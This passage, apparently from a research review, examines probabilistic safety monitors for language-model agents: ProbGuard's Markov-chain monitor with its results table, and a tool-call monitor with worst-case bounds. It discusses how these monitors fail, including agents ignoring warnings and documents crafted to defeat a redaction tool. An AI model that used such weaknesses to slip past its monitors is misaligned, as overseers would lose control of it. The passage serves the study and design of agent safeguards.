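*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain for a simulated household agent that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each state records the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a limit θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

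| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent prevents most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserve more of the work, but the agent can ignore them, so a shield that relied on them would fail the execution premise. With θ = 0.9, the monitor is meant to step in when the risk exceeds 10 per cent, yet 14 per cent of outcomes were unsafe.

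The dynamics premise is also weak. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, while their PAC analysis requires between 530 and 100,000 in the household tasks. Even that many runs would guarantee the estimated safety probability only to within 0.1, which is more than the crossing's whole threshold. They acknowledge that the experiments test usefulness and do not certify the models. They also warn that the PAC guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states, which may hide how earlier events affect what the agent does next.

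*AgentAssay* (2026) rejects explicit models for language-model agents and relies on statistical tests instead, because natural language makes the state space effectively infinite. *ProbGuard* shows that engineers can still build a small model by choosing a few questions about the state. But they have to show that the answers contain everything relevant to safety, which is hard when one sentence in a document can change what the agent does. The abstraction premise is probably the weakest of the five for these agents.

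*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) instead describes a monitor that checks each proposed tool call before it runs, without modelling the agent's behaviour. The monitor uses logical rules to trace how sensitive data could have reached the call, and blocks the call if an upper bound on the probability of a violation is too high. This bound depends partly on Clopper-Pearson limits on how often tools such as a redaction program fail.

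The method assumes nothing about how errors depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, a call to an outside service uses two messages, which are sensitive with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that checks each probability against a limit of 0.5 lets the call through. But if the messages are never sensitive at the same time, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.70, so a monitor that uses the worst case blocks the call. Using the worst case resembles planning against the adversary in an RMDP, except that the adversary here chooses how the errors coincide.

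The bound assumes that attackers cannot change the tools' failure rates. A document written to get past the redaction program can break this assumption, and measurements on ordinary documents won't reveal the problem. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving such tools only trusted inputs or training them to resist manipulation, but consider validating the assumption beyond the scope of their paper.

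Few studies so far combine probabilities with formal checks of these agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies *ProbGuard* as the only study in its collection that addresses probabilistic safety, and mentions *AgentGuard* as related work outside the collection. It found no study in the collection that applies PRISM-style model checking to an agent's plans, although Koohestani cites one such system, VeriPlan.

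*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps a memory between sessions may no longer behave as it did when its developers approved it, and recommends memory checkpoints so that developers can return the agent to an earlier state. A Markov chain learned from the agent's old behaviour becomes wrong after such a change. An RMDP that describes only the agent's environment would remain valid, because a change in the agent's behaviour is a change of policy, and a secure set covers every policy its shield allows. To use such an RMDP, engineers would need a finite model of how files, tools and other people respond to the agent, with uncertainty sets wide enough to include an attacker.
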